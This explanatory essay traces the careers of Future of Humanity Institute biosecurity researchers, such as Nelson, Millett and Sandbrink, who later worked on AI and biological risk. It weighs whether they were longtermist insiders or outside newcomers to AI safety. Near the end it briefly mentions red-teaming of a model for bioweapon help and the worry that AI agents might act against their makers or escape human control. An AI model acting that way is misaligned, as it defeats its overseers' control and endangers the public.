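# Longtermist biosecurity researchers who moved into AI risk work: insiders or newcomers?

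## Who these researchers are and what the dispute is about

Biosecurity is the work of preventing and preparing for outbreaks of dangerous disease, especially those that people cause by accident or on purpose. From about 2023, a number of biosecurity researchers began working on risks from artificial intelligence. They tested whether AI models could help someone make a pathogen, advised governments on AI policy, or joined AI companies. Some had previously worked at institutions where AI had been a concern for years, so it is unclear whether they joined AI safety from outside or changed subject within a community they already belonged to. The answer matters because AI safety has a reputation for insularity. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes "a small, homogeneous community" that depends on a few like-minded funders. Bringing in specialists from an unrelated field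 would make that community somewhat less insular, and would do more than having existing members change subject.

Cassidy Nelson's career shows why the question is hard to settle. She studied neuroscience and then medicine, and worked in hospitals for five years. In the Future of Life Institute's profile *Cassidy Nelson*, she says she came across effective altruism, "became convinced by long-termist arguments" and changed career. She earned a master's in public health, met existential risk researchers at effective altruism conferences, and became a Research Scholar at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), an Oxford group that operated from 2005 to 2024 and studied threats to human survival. Later, at a British think tank, she and Rose used *Report launch* to present a report on how AI tools might make each step of developing a biological weapon easier.

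Her official biography at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, *Cassidy Nelson*, is accurate but gives quite a different impression. It covers her years as a doctor in Australia, biosecurity research at the University of Oxford, consulting for the World Health Organization and a fellowship at Johns Hopkins, without mentioning effective altruism or FHI by name. Someone who read only that page would take her for a public-health physician who had recently turned to AI.

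### Effective altruism and catastrophic biological risk

Effective altruism is a movement and research community whose members try to find out what helps others most, and then do it. Its early projects included malaria bednets and deworming, and its members now also work on animal welfare, biosecurity and AI. Many of them, though not all, accept longtermism, the view that protecting the long-run future is a key moral priority. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who founded FHI, uses "existential risk" to mean a threat that could cause human extinction or destroy the potential of intelligent life on Earth, according to *The existential risk space of climate change*. Longtermists give such risks great weight even when they are unlikely, because extinction would also prevent every later generation from existing.

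Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, applied this argument to biology. One of their estimates starts from a study by Gryphon Scientific, an American biosecurity consultancy, which put the yearly chance that an accident in US research on dangerous pathogens would cause a global pandemic at 0.002% to 0.1%. They doubled that to allow for deliberate misuse, then multiplied it by four on the assumption that the United States does a quarter of such research, which gives 0.016% to 0.8% a year. They then assumed that one such pandemic in 10,000 would end humanity, a number they call somewhat arbitrary, and arrived at a yearly extinction risk of 1.6 to 80 in 100 million. An informal survey at a 2008 Oxford conference had produced a median estimate of 2% for extinction through an engineered pandemic by 2100. Spread evenly, that is roughly 2 in 10,000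 a year, hundreds of times the top of Millett and Snyder-Beattie's range. They still conclude that reducing extinction risk can buy more health per dollar than ordinary biosecurity work, and the case is stronger the more weight one gives to people not yet born.

A global catastrophic biological risk is the risk of a natural, accidental or deliberate biological event large enough to threaten civilisation. Authors set the threshold differently. Millett and Snyder-Beattie loosely put it at 100 million deaths. *For the Good of the Globe* uses a definition from Schoch-Spana and colleagues, which requires a disaster beyond the combined ability of governments and the private sector to contain. Yassif, Korol and Kane (2023), in *Guarding Against Catastrophic Biological Risks*, require severe damage to human civilisation, possibly enough to jeopardise its survival.

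Zabel (2017), speaking for Open Philanthropy, a funder with close ties to effective altruism, said in *Biosecurity as an EA Cause Area* that the biosecurity field mostly discussed much smaller risks than those that concern longtermists. Until recently, she said, talk of more than a million deaths had been "kind of taboo". She added that few effective altruists worked in biosecurity and encouraged more to enter. Anyone who took her advice and then moved on to AI after 2023 would look, on a short CV, like a biosecurity specialist arriving from another field.

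The field covers several kinds of work. *The vital importance of a web of prevention for effective biosafety* sets out the traditional split between public-health measures against natural disease, laboratory safety against accidents, and biosecurity in the narrow sense, including disarmament, against deliberate attack. Specialists may therefore be doctors who track outbreaks, virologists who study how pathogens spread, laboratory inspectors, or people who draft policy on vaccine stockpiles. Some come from arms-control diplomacy. Piers Millett, for example, spent more than a decade working for the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons, according to SB7's *Piers Millett*. 80,000 Hours' *Pandemic prevention and biosecurity*, a guide from a careers organisation with roots in effective altruism, adds engineers who design respirators and founders who can get them made.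 The guide rates AI safety as a more pressing problem than pandemic prevention.

### Why AI developers and governments wanted them

By 2023 language models could answer technical questions in biology well enough to worry their makers, and few AI engineers had the expertise to judge whether an answer was dangerous. Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, separated the risks of language models from those of biological design tools, which are AI systems specialised for tasks such as designing proteins. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, drew on that paper and on Nelson and Rose's 2023 report when it told the US standards agency NIST that AI might both lower the barriers for non-experts and increase the harm a biological agent could do. Anthropic had biosecurity experts spend more than 150 hours over six months trying to extract harmful information from its model,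 and its *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* reported that the model could sometimes give detailed answers at an expert's level. In September 2023 the British government's Frontier AI Taskforce gave biosecurity as one of its reasons for independent testing. By the end of October its chair, Hogarth (2023), counted 11 partner organisations across biosecurity, cybersecurity and deceptive behaviour in AI. IT Security Guru's *Frontier AI Taskforce harnesses industry leaders to research development risks* (2023) reported that one of the Taskforce's contracts went to Gryphon Scientific, whose pandemic estimates Millett and Snyder-Beattie had used six years before.

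Rules and company policies then made the demand more durable. Peppin and colleagues (2025) note that a US executive order, since rescinded, made biological threats a focus of model testing, and that the EU's AI Act also refers to them. Anthropic has said that every safety framework from a leading AI developer mentions biological risk. Government employment has been less stable. Two former US government experts told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the National Security Council's health-security unit had closed.

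### Three categories and the tests behind them

Here, an insider is someone who held a post or training place at a longtermist institution before starting AI work. A funded specialist had a conventional biosecurity career, but her employer or project took longtermist money. An outside newcomer had no such post, training place or funding. These labels describe careers and funding, not beliefs, since a person can spend two years at an institute without adopting its founder's philosophy.

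A researcher's earlier employer is the easiest thing to check, because people publish where they have worked. The Future of Humanity Institute's Biosecurity Research Group listed existential risk as a research subject, so a job there counts as longtermist. A job at a hospital or a treaty secretariat does not. Places such as the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security are harder to classify, because it is a university centre with conventional public-health concerns but was also, according to Zabel, Open Philanthropy's biggest biosecurity grantee in 2017.

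Classifying researchers by their funder covers that case but also includes a great many other people. 80,000 Hours calls Open Philanthropy, which took the name Coefficient Giving in late 2025, the largest funder of biosecurity work. One of its former programme officers managed about $40 million in grants that "rebuilt the field", according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's biography *Jaime M. Yassif, PhD*. Zabel had described a field so short of money that people were leaving it. A grant is therefore weak evidence about its recipient, who may have had no other funder to ask.

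Training programmes have a similar problem. The Johns Hopkins fellowship for emerging leaders in biosecurity admitted Nelson. Open Philanthropy's *Andrew Snyder-Beattie* and a European Leadership Network profile report that it also admitted Andrew Snyder-Beattie and Jonas Sandbrink. All three also worked at FHI, so the fellowship adds little in their cases, and it would prove little about a fellow who had no such post. Among newer programmes, 80,000 Hours recommends a biosecurity track at MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, and several fellowships that combine AI and biology from the start. Someone who enters the field through one of these has hardly moved from biosecurity to AI.

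Researchers' statements that they hold longtermist views are good evidence that they do, and Nelson's own statement about longtermist arguments is explicit. Her later biography leaves out longtermism, which shows that such an omission is very weak evidence about a researcher's views.

Discipline is a different test because it concerns people's knowledge rather than their connections. It can also show that someone moved between fields in the opposite direction from the one expected. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Richard Moulange*, Moulange is working on a doctorate in biomedical machine learning, has been a fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI, and holds a post in AI and biosecurity. Calling him a biosecurity specialist who moved into AI may get the order wrong.

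A hypothetical virologist with fifteen years of laboratory and university experience takes a job at an AI company in 2024, testing its models. She counts as an insider by some criteria and a newcomer by others.

| Test | Her record | Category it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier employer | A national public-health laboratory, then a university health-security centre | Outside newcomer |
| Training programme | A ten-week summer fellowship at an institute for existential risk | Insider |
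| Funder | An Open Philanthropy grant covered part of her university salary | Funded specialist |
| Self-description | "Virologist", with no mention of effective altruism | Outside newcomer, weakly |
| Discipline | Virology, with no earlier work on AI | Fits all three |

By the definitions above she is an insider, because a training place is enough. Classifying her by ten weeks of training rather than fifteen years of conventional service seems wrong as a description of her, but the rule is defensible for a count because it depends only on whether she had any earlier contact with the community. But even brief contact makes someone an insider, regardless of how long they spent in conventional service, so a high count of insiders would partly reflect the definition. It is safer to give the test along with the category.

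### What "more diverse" could mean

A claim that these specialists made AI safety more diverse may be about demographics, such as race, sex, nationality or class. *Whose Safety?* (2026) criticises AI safety on such grounds and argues that the field's intellectual roots make anti-Blackness especially hard to address within it. Recruiting from biosecurity would not obviously correct a demographic imbalance. Nelson said in her Future of Life Institute profile that women were a minority in both existential-risk research and biosecurity, though she thought the proportion was changing.

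The claim may instead be about disciplines, in which case it is easy to support. A virologist who joins a group of programmers adds a discipline, wherever she worked before. *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (Mount, 2026) reports on a roundtable of academic, industry and government experts from AI, biology and technology policy. The Federation of American Scientists held the roundtable in partnership with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit long concerned with existential risk, so an event can include a wide range of disciplines even when a familiar organization helps host it.

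Transformer's article is mostly about institutional diversity, which depends on who employs and funds researchers. It describes how METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, hired people from Coefficient Giving, 80,000 Hours and another funder in the same circle. The article discloses that Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder. An insider from FHI adds no institutional diversity, even if her degree is unusual.

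The dispute is also about what people assume before they look at the evidence, such as how likely a civilisation-ending event is or how much future people matter. Ahmed and colleagues, in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, argue that overlapping communities interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk have merged into one "epistemic community" with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) reads their work as a warning about monoculture. A conventional biosecurity specialist might well bring different assumptions. Zabel acknowledged in 2017 that many in the field would dispute Open Philanthropy's view that deliberate attacks were the largest danger and natural outbreaks a small one. But she also hoped to build up a field of researchers who "care about the same risks we care about".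 If grants were given on that basis, the specialists who received them would share more of the insiders' assumptions than their CVs suggest.

### What studies have measured

No published study appears to have counted the biosecurity researchers who moved into AI work or traced where they came from. Ahmed and colleagues come closest in subject, but they studied web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, research papers and prize competitions, and did not follow people from one field to another. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) is a large-scale analysis of the separation between AI safety and AI ethics, not of movement from biosecurity into AI. In the questionnaire in *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), researchers report how long they have worked on AI and whether their area is technical, normative, sociotechnical or governance. Those answers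 would not show whether a respondent used to be a virologist.

A proper count would need dates for each person's jobs, fellowships and grants, and a rule for classifying jobs that belong to both fields. The Effective Altruism *Opportunities Board* lists one such job, on a chemical and biological team in London that evaluates AI systems, under both AI safety and biosecurity.

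## Institutional history: biosecurity and AI governance at one institute and one funder

Cassidy Nelson, Piers Millett, Andrew Snyder-Beattie and Jonas Sandbrink all worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, where a few dozen people studied engineered pandemics and AI. If the institute's biosecurity researchers spent years beside colleagues who worried about AI, it is hard to call them newcomers when they later worked on AI themselves.

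The fullest history of the institute comes from a member of its staff. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, warns that his account will "not be unbiased, nor complete". Some check on it comes from *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, for which the journalist Ough interviewed former staff for the magazine *Asterisk*. He is only partly an outsider, since *Asterisk* discloses that it takes money from Open Philanthropy, which was also FHI's biggest donor. He also heard little from Oxford, where the chair of the philosophy faculty declined an interview and the university answered his questions with the statement it had already issued on the closure.

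### AI first, then a biology team

FHI began in 2005 with a three-year grant from James Martin, an IT entrepreneur turned philanthropist. At first Bostrom had only three salaried researchers, and their main subject was the ethics of human enhancement. Catastrophic risk was another interest, and in 2008 the institute held a conference on it that covered AI among several topics.

AI became a main subject at FHI because of a book Bostrom began writing in 2009. The book was about existential risk in general, but its chapter on AI grew until it became the whole book, which he published in 2014 as *Superintelligence*. Sandberg dates the institute's turn towards AI from a conference in January 2011, where participants read an early manuscript. FHI hired Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey as technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012.

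Sandberg gives no date for the biosafety team but places it in the expansion that followed *Superintelligence*, when FHI had more money and its staff could start their own groups. Some biological work came earlier. One of his photographs shows Bostrom with the AI researcher Stuart Russell in Berlin in September 2014, after a biosecurity workshop at the German Foreign Ministry. By December 2017 Snyder-Beattie was representing FHI in Geneva at a meeting on the Biological Weapons Convention. But AI had been a main subject at FHI since 2011, so people who joined a dedicated biology team probably knew that they were joining an institute famous for its work on AI.

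The office was also too small to keep the two subjects far apart. Another photograph, from 2014, shows Snyder-Beattie and Bostrom mailing copies of *Superintelligence* to various people. This doesn't show that Snyder-Beattie agreed with the book, but he almost certainly knew its argument.

In 2017 Allan Dafoe joined FHI and set up its Governance of AI Program. It was founded on the view that even if researchers learned how to make AI safe, someone would still have to make sure developers and governments used the method. The programme grew into FHI's largest team and left the university in 2021 to become the independent Centre for the Governance of AI.

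The Research Scholars Programme followed in 2018, under the mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt. It gave young researchers two years at the institute, and Nelson joined through it. According to Sandberg, FHI started the programme because job applicants were often too narrow and had too little interest in connecting their research with anyone else's. The programme therefore sought people interested in subjects other than their own. In the same year, FHI began funding doctoral students at Oxford whose work fitted its main concerns. They came from clinical medicine, zoology, law, engineering and computer science. A zoologist on one of these scholarships brought another discipline to FHI, but also spent her formative years as a researcher in a place where AI was the biggest topic.

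At its peak, just before the pandemic, FHI had around 40 staff, along with interns, summer fellows and visitors. Sandberg recalls that he often didn't reach his office because colleagues drew him into conversations on the way. His history also shows that AI was a larger subject than biological risk, with about eight pages on AI and little more than one on biological risk.

### One funder for both subjects

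Until 2016 FHI's money came mainly from the Oxford Martin School, a reinsurance company and a few private donors, who together gave a little over £4 million by Sandberg's figures. Open Philanthropy then gave £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. The 2018 grant alone was about three times what the earlier funders had given in more than a decade.

The £13.3 million was the most FHI could receive. According to Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — Work on Global Catastrophic Risks*, the awards ran over three years and part of the money depended on whether FHI managed to hire people. The Oxford Martin School's *£13.3m boost for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute* (2018) put the up-front commitment at £6 million and called the donation the largest in the philosophy faculty's history. Sandberg says much of the money remained unspent because the faculty had too few administrators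 to handle the hiring and later stopped the hiring.

Good Ventures, the foundation that made this donation with Open Philanthropy, said the largest parts were for Cotton-Barratt's training programme and for recruiting and keeping staff in biosecurity and in the Governance of AI Program. Nick Beckstead, who investigated the whole package for the funder, had co-written a 2014 FHI report on unprecedented technological risks with Bostrom, Cotton-Barratt and others.

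Later grants paid for people at the start of their careers. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — New DPhil Positions* records $939,263 for doctoral places in February 2020, and Open Philanthropy gave the Research Scholars Programme a further $1,586,224. The funder's Committee for Effective Altruism Support handled both grants. In 2021 Open Philanthropy added $3,121,861 for research scholars.

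This is good evidence that the funder saw biological and AI risk as parts of one problem, but it is weaker evidence about the people it funded. A medical student on an FHI scholarship, for example, may never have read the grant page or dealt with the committee.

### How Zabel compared the two risks

Claire Zabel's 2017 talk for Open Philanthropy gives a better idea of what the funder hoped to get from the people it supported. She tried to interest effective altruists in biosecurity by comparing it with AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. She chose that comparison because her listeners knew AI alignment much better.

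Zabel thought that biological risk was less likely than AI to damage the far future. A well-designed AI might also bring enormous benefits, whereas the best result in biosecurity is that no disaster happens. She expected the danger in biology to come mostly from people who meant harm, and in AI more from well-meaning or curious researchers. A few laboratories had most of the relevant capabilities in AI, while millions of people might one day be able to cause a biological disaster. But defenders against a pathogen could develop countermeasures without the cooperation of whoever made it.

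So she ranked AI as the greater danger but still urged people to enter biosecurity, partly because it suited effective altruists with "a slightly different set of skills and interests", especially in policy and the biomedical sciences. A doctor in the audience could have agreed with all of this, including the ranking, and chosen biosecurity because she had a medical degree. Once AI developers needed people who understood pathogens, the doctor could have moved to AI without changing her views. The talk doesn't show how many listeners reasoned this way, but the funder's own pitch for biosecurity was consistent with doing so.

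Zabel also wanted recruits who took the idea of "astronomical waste" seriously. "Astronomical Waste", a 2003 paper by Bostrom, made the longtermist case for putting extinction risk ahead of faster progress. Zabel said that most people found the idea wacky or had never heard of it, and that biosecurity would benefit from more people who didn't dismiss it. She praised FHI's biosecurity work in the same talk. The funder's recruitment for a different field therefore drew on at least one premise from FHI's founder.

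In 2017 the two fields had a funder in common and an audience that followed both, but Zabel knew of nobody with technical training in AI who had tried to move into biosecurity. When an audience member asked how easily someone trained in machine learning could contribute to biosecurity, she said, "I don't know. I've never seen anyone try."

### Joint work before ChatGPT

Three years later, two of FHI's AI governance researchers helped write a biosecurity paper. In *The biosecurity benefits of genetic engineering attribution*, Lewis, Jordan and colleagues (2020) wanted investigators to be able to work out who had made an engineered organism after an accident or attack. Genetic engineers can usually reach the same result in several ways, and their training, habits and resources determine which genes they use and how they insert them. Together these choices form a "methodological signature",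 which a machine-learning program can learn to match to a laboratory.

A first attempt in 2018 identified the right laboratory 48% of the time. A newer system reached 70% when choosing among more than 1,000 laboratories, using a public database of about 70,000 submissions from 37 countries. Lewis and colleagues cautioned that the engineers in the database had published openly and had no reason to hide, while an attacker might imitate someone else's style. The technique is still unfinished, and *Tracing engineered biothreats with AI forensics* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2025) offered five recommendations for improving it.

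The paper has 18 authors, five of them from FHI. Of those five, Gregory Lewis, Nelson and Millett worked on biosecurity, and Dafoe and Jade Leung worked on AI governance. Most of the others came from conventional institutions such as Stanford, Georgetown, Johns Hopkins and the US National Defense University. The collaboration is clear evidence that FHI's biosecurity and AI governance teams worked together two years before ChatGPT, and the Centre for the Governance of AI lists the paper among its own publications. But the paper also connected Dafoe and Leung with many people outside the longtermist world, and co-authoring it did not make those people insiders. It treats machine learning as a forensic tool, not as a danger, and the people who crossed fields were AI researchers helping with biology.

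The pandemic led more researchers to move in that direction. Sandberg singles out one piece of FHI's Covid research, a study of which government measures slowed the virus. Jan Brauner and J. Salvatier were among its authors, and both have also co-written surveys in which AI researchers forecast the future of their field.

One later paper bears more closely on the moves after 2023. In September 2022 Sandbrink published an article on differential technology development, the strategy of advancing protective technologies ahead of dangerous ones, which Bostrom had proposed twenty years earlier. His four co-authors included Sandberg and Dafoe, one of the founders of AI governance research. Sandbrink had therefore already written with Dafoe when his own paper on AI and biological misuse came out the following year.

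*Future Proof* (Ord, Mercer and Dannreuther, 2021) covers both biosecurity and AI. Ord, Mercer and Dannreuther led the report for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, and advised the government on "extreme risks", including human extinction. They chose biosecurity and AI because they thought policymakers gave both much less attention than climate change or nuclear weapons. Nelson, Lewis and Millett, all at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), contributed the biosecurity chapter. Jess Whittlestone at Cambridge, Markus Anderljung at FHI, and Leung, who had by then moved to OpenAI, contributed the AI chapter. Nelson and Leung both sat on the think tank's board. In an FHI news item, Angus Mercer, the think tank's chief executive, stressed "risks from pandemics and AI".

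The chapters themselves barely meet. The biosecurity team asked for:

- a single body responsible for every kind of biological threat, at £1 million a year
- a £3 million prize for software that can spot unfamiliar pathogens in a patient's sample
- a council to connect bioscientists with security officials
- compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA

The AI team's proposals included £600,000 a year to track progress in AI, more technical experts in government and a commitment to keep AI out of the command of nuclear weapons. None of the nine main recommendations in the two chapters deals with the use of AI to make a biological weapon, the subject that later brought biosecurity specialists to AI companies.

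*Future Proof*, the report by Ord and colleagues, shows that Nelson, Lewis and Millett agreed with Open Philanthropy about biology. Their chapter treats human-caused pandemics as a greater worry this century than natural ones, much as Zabel had. It doesn't show what they thought about AI. The warning that a human-level AI without human values would be an extreme risk is in the other chapter, which is credited to other people. The report's official page lists Nelson, Lewis and Millett among its 11 authors, so they were at least content to appear beside that warning.

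### How far colleagues agreed

FHI had no single view of AI for its biosecurity staff to accept or reject. Eric Drexler, one of its senior researchers, argued in 2019 that much AI safety research was wrong to picture advanced AI as an agent with goals of its own, and that a collection of specialised AI services might bring most of the benefits with fewer of the risks. FHI's surveys of AI experts found little consensus on when powerful systems would arrive. Given this much disagreement among AI researchers, nobody can infer a biosecurity researcher's opinion of AI from the fact that she worked at FHI.

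The institute also gave its subgroups wide autonomy, and the biosecurity team kept up many connections of its own. The Future of Humanity Institute's page for the group discusses existential risk, but it also lists advising the US National Academy of Sciences and the UK Synthetic Biology Leadership Council, and running safety and security at iGEM, an international genetic engineering competition. A team member could have spent most of her week with conventional scientists and officials.

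Length of stay is another complication. FHI gave people contracts of two or three years, and Sandberg guesses that it offered an extension to about 30% of them. He thinks this kept those who loved the work. If so, a researcher who stayed for six years had probably absorbed more of the institute's outlook than one who left after two, although some who left early may have found a better job.

### The freeze and the closure

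FHI's decline began in 2020, when the philosophy faculty stopped it from hiring and raising funds. Sandberg blames the faculty's slow and rigid administration. He says one small grant took 308 emails to reach FHI's account after the funder and the university had both approved it. Ough confirms that the freeze began in late 2020, but says the university sometimes relaxed it after negotiation.

Ough also gives more space than Sandberg does to FHI's own part in the quarrel. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had once helped run the institute, wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Cotton-Barratt resigned in August 2021 with a letter that praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but criticised his management. Sandberg concedes that FHI put too little effort into university politics, but his history of the final years leaves out an episode that Ough covers at length. In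 January 2023 Bostrom published an apology for a racist email he wrote in 1996, and Oxford suspended him while it investigated. That August the university told him that it did not consider him a racist and believed his apology was sincere. Bostrom says the university denied any connection between the email and the closure.

Ough's reporting makes the institute look closer to its funder and to effective altruism than Sandberg's account does. FHI asked Open Philanthropy to press Oxford's vice-chancellor to give the institute more autonomy, and staff told Ough that this was badly received. In 2021 the institute moved to Trajan House, which it shared with the Centre for Effective Altruism and similar charities. Sandberg also mentions the move, and explains that the planners wanted people from different organisations to mix over lunch. The biosecurity researchers had their own room there but ate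 in the same place as everyone else.

By June 2022 FHI's headcount had fallen back to its 2017 level. In late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024. Its decline overlapped with the period when governments and AI companies began to look for people who understood pathogens. Anyone still on the biosecurity team in 2022 would soon need another job, whatever they thought about AI. That need may explain some of the moves better than any change of priorities, though neither Sandberg nor Ough records when or why each member of the team left.

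## Career records: where the biosecurity researchers came from and went

Published biographies show which of some FHI biosecurity researchers went on to work on AI after their time at the institute. The fairer count starts with FHI's biosecurity staff, whatever they did next. Starting with people known for AI work would be useless, because everyone counted would have moved.

Six people qualify as FHI biosecurity researchers. Gregory Lewis, Cassidy Nelson, Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie wrote papers that Sandberg cites in his pages on biological risk, and other records confirm that all four worked on biosecurity at FHI. Jonas Sandbrink and Janvi Ahuja qualify because their own biographies mention research on dangerous diseases at the institute. These names come from papers, announcements and biographies, so the list is probably incomplete.

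Sandberg also mentions three people, including himself, whose place on the team is unclear. Sandberg wrote about nearly everything FHI studied. Jan Brauner was first author of the study of government measures against Covid. David Manheim worked with Lewis on a dataset of accidents from 1975 to 2016 that exposed people to dangerous pathogens. Leaving these three out probably lowers the share who worked on AI, since Sandberg and Brauner have both published on it.

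In the table, "work on AI risk" means a post or publication about dangers from AI. This excludes the 2020 paper by Lewis, Nelson, Millett and others on tracing engineered organisms, which treated machine learning as a forensic tool. A blank means the entry is unconfirmed, not "none". The last column gives the latest post each person lists, which may be out of date because most of the biographies are undated.

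| Researcher | Training | First biosecurity post | Longtermist post | Earliest known work on AI risk | Latest post listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gregory Lewis | Medicine, public health, Oxford doctorate in mathematical biology | | FHI, from October 2017 | | Forecaster, Good Judgment |
| Cassidy Nelson | Medicine, public health, Oxford doctorate in biology | Doctor in human biosecurity and public health, Australia | FHI, where she co-led the biosecurity team | Report with Rose on AI and biological weapons, 2023 | Head of biosecurity policy, Centre for Long-Term Resilience |
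| Piers Millett | Science policy, research methods, international security | Biological Weapons Convention, more than a decade | FHI, senior research fellow | | International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science |
| Andrew Snyder-Beattie | Oxford doctorate in zoology | FHI | FHI for five years, then Open Philanthropy | | Head of biosecurity grants, Open Philanthropy |
| Jonas Sandbrink | Medical sciences, Oxford doctorate in progress | | FHI | Paper on AI and biological misuse, 2023 | Biosecurity researcher, Oxford |
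| Janvi Ahuja | Oxford doctorate in progress, on infectious disease modelling | | FHI, doctoral candidate | Fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI, year unknown | Research affiliate, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative |

Between them, the six had expertise in medicine, zoology, statistics and arms control, but all except Millett had taken an Oxford doctorate or were working towards one. The same five also held the Johns Hopkins fellowship for emerging leaders in biosecurity, according to their published biographies, including The Org's *Gregory Lewis* and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Janvi Ahuja*. Nelson did her doctorate in the research group of Michael Bonsall, who also published with Snyder-Beattie on the natural risk of human extinction and on whether intelligent life is rare.

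### Two doctors with similar records

Lewis and Nelson had similar backgrounds. Lewis trained in hospitals in Milton Keynes and Oxford and as a public health registrar, a doctor specialising in the health of whole populations. He joined FHI as a doctoral scholar to study catastrophic risks from biotechnology. Nelson worked as a doctor in human biosecurity and communicable disease in Australia, according to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience's *CLTR appoints Dr Cassidy Nelson as Head of Biosecurity Policy*, and also advised a biodefence commission in Washington.

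Nelson's research at FHI was still about disease. In a University of Oxford profile, she described a Covid study that compared three kinds of diagnostic tool. She was most interested in nanopore sequencing, which reads the genetic material in a sample directly and so can detect a pathogen that nobody thought to test for. Her listed interests were clinical medicine, pathology, epidemiology and biosecurity policy, and did not include AI.

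Nelson's and Lewis's records differ after FHI. Nelson went to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, which had published recommendations on both biology and AI in *Future Proof*, and in 2023 she and Rose wrote about AI and biological weapons. Lewis has no confirmed work on AI risk. The Org still lists him at FHI, which closed in April 2024, so that profile doesn't show what he did next. If he stayed with biology, the comparison would suggest that a researcher's next employer mattered more than the years at FHI, but two careers, one with a gap in the record, are weak evidence for that.

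The think tank's announcement of Nelson's appointment mentions FHI, but her staff biography on the same website doesn't, so anyone relying on the biography alone would count her as an outside newcomer rather than an insider. Omissions like this can only make insiders look like newcomers, so a count based on short biographies will tend to find too many newcomers.

### From the weapons treaty to FHI

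Millett had by far the longest career before joining the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). When FHI announced him as its "first international policy specialist on biotechnology", he had spent more than a decade working for the Biological Weapons Convention. He had also co-founded a consultancy on the safe use of biology in manufacturing and was advising the World Health Organization on research for public health emergencies.

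He continued that kind of work at FHI. In early 2017, according to FHI, he briefed the World Health Organization on which pathogens to prioritise and worked on how Britain should govern biotechnology after Brexit. Later that year he reviewed British plans for reporting biological threats. FHI noted two updates later that he was also raising existential risk with the Asia-Pacific Biosafety Association and with synthetic biologists in Europe. When FHI hired him, he was already writing a short review that connected biological weapons, biotechnology and existential risk, very likely the paper he published with Snyder-Beattie in 2017. So FHI gained a conventional biosecurity expert who also raised its main concern with others in his field.

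The definition makes Millett an insider because his FHI post came before any known AI work. It would classify a student who had never worked anywhere else the same way, but Millett is more accurately described as a treaty specialist who joined a longtermist institute in mid-career. He is the best example among the six for the claim that AI safety gained people with different experience. He is a much worse example for the claim that it gained people who doubt that extinction risk deserves special attention, since he has argued in print that it does.

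His connection with AI is slight in any case. Like Nelson and Sandbrink, he signed the *Statement on Biosecurity Risks at the Convergence of AI and the Life Sciences* from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit that also works on biological threats. The signatories warn that AI could make it easier to build a biological weapon, help someone design a pathogen worse than anything in nature, and help attackers evade disease surveillance and the screening of DNA orders.

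Nearly all of this concerns people who misuse AI. A passage on AI agents that run scientific research comes closest to the older worry in AI safety, that an AI system might act against its makers' intentions. Without careful oversight, such agents might accidentally increase biological risks. A biosecurity specialist could sign the statement without changing jobs or taking a view on whether an advanced AI might escape human control. Millett appears to have done so, since the list of signatories gives his affiliation as a biosecurity organisation.

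### Sandbrink's path to Google DeepMind

Sandbrink is the only one of the six with a confirmed post at an AI developer, and he did not have a long career before joining FHI. He took a bachelor's degree in medical sciences at Oxford, then studied how infectious diseases spread and researched platform vaccines, which use one basic design that manufacturers can adapt to a new pathogen. According to the European Leadership Network, he turned to the security side of new technologies only after that. At FHI he worked on the risks of emerging technologies and on preventing catastrophic biological events.

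He also earned many credentials outside the longtermist world. Besides the Johns Hopkins fellowship, he held one on ending bioweapons at the Council on Strategic Risks, interned in the German parliament and consulted for NTI's biological programme. In 2020 he was on the team that won a competition for the next generation of biosecurity specialists. He later advised the UK Cabinet Office on biological security and Google DeepMind on biosecurity, while listing his Oxford doctorate as unfinished.

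Sandbrink's 2023 paper on AI and biological misuse fits this record. FHI's biosecurity researchers had been asking for years how other technologies might help an attacker. In 2020, for example, Nelson and Sandberg published *Who should we fear more: biohackers, disgruntled postdocs, or bad governments?*, a study of which attackers become most dangerous as biotechnology improves. Sandbrink had to learn what the new AI tools could do, but he could keep the rest of his approach.

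His title at Google DeepMind was biosecurity adviser, and his biography gives his current subject as the implications of synthetic biology and AI for biological security. He began working on AI because it had become relevant to the subject he already studied, so it is a little misleading to say he left one field for another. The same is true of Nelson, whose title still refers only to biosecurity.

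The paper was well timed for his career because it came out in the year that governments and AI companies started looking for people with his knowledge. It is unclear whether it won him the advisory work, since his biography gives no dates for either the Cabinet Office or Google DeepMind, and he may already have been advising one of them when he wrote it. The order matters for understanding why specialists moved. If the paper came first, he saw the problem and then found employers who agreed, but if he already had the job, demand from AI developers may have drawn him in.

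Sandbrink is an insider by every test based on employers, because he worked at FHI before he published on AI, but he also had experience outside the institute. An official who met him at the Cabinet Office would have dealt with someone who knew vaccines and treaties and had also written with Dafoe, the founder of FHI's AI governance programme.

### From FHI researcher to funder

Snyder-Beattie took a different route and became a research funder. He came to FHI from a startup in personalised medicine. According to Open Philanthropy, he spent five years at the institute, first as a programme manager and later as director of research, and developed programmes on subjects including biosecurity and systemic risk. He seems to have taken up biosecurity at FHI, whereas Millett had worked on it before joining.

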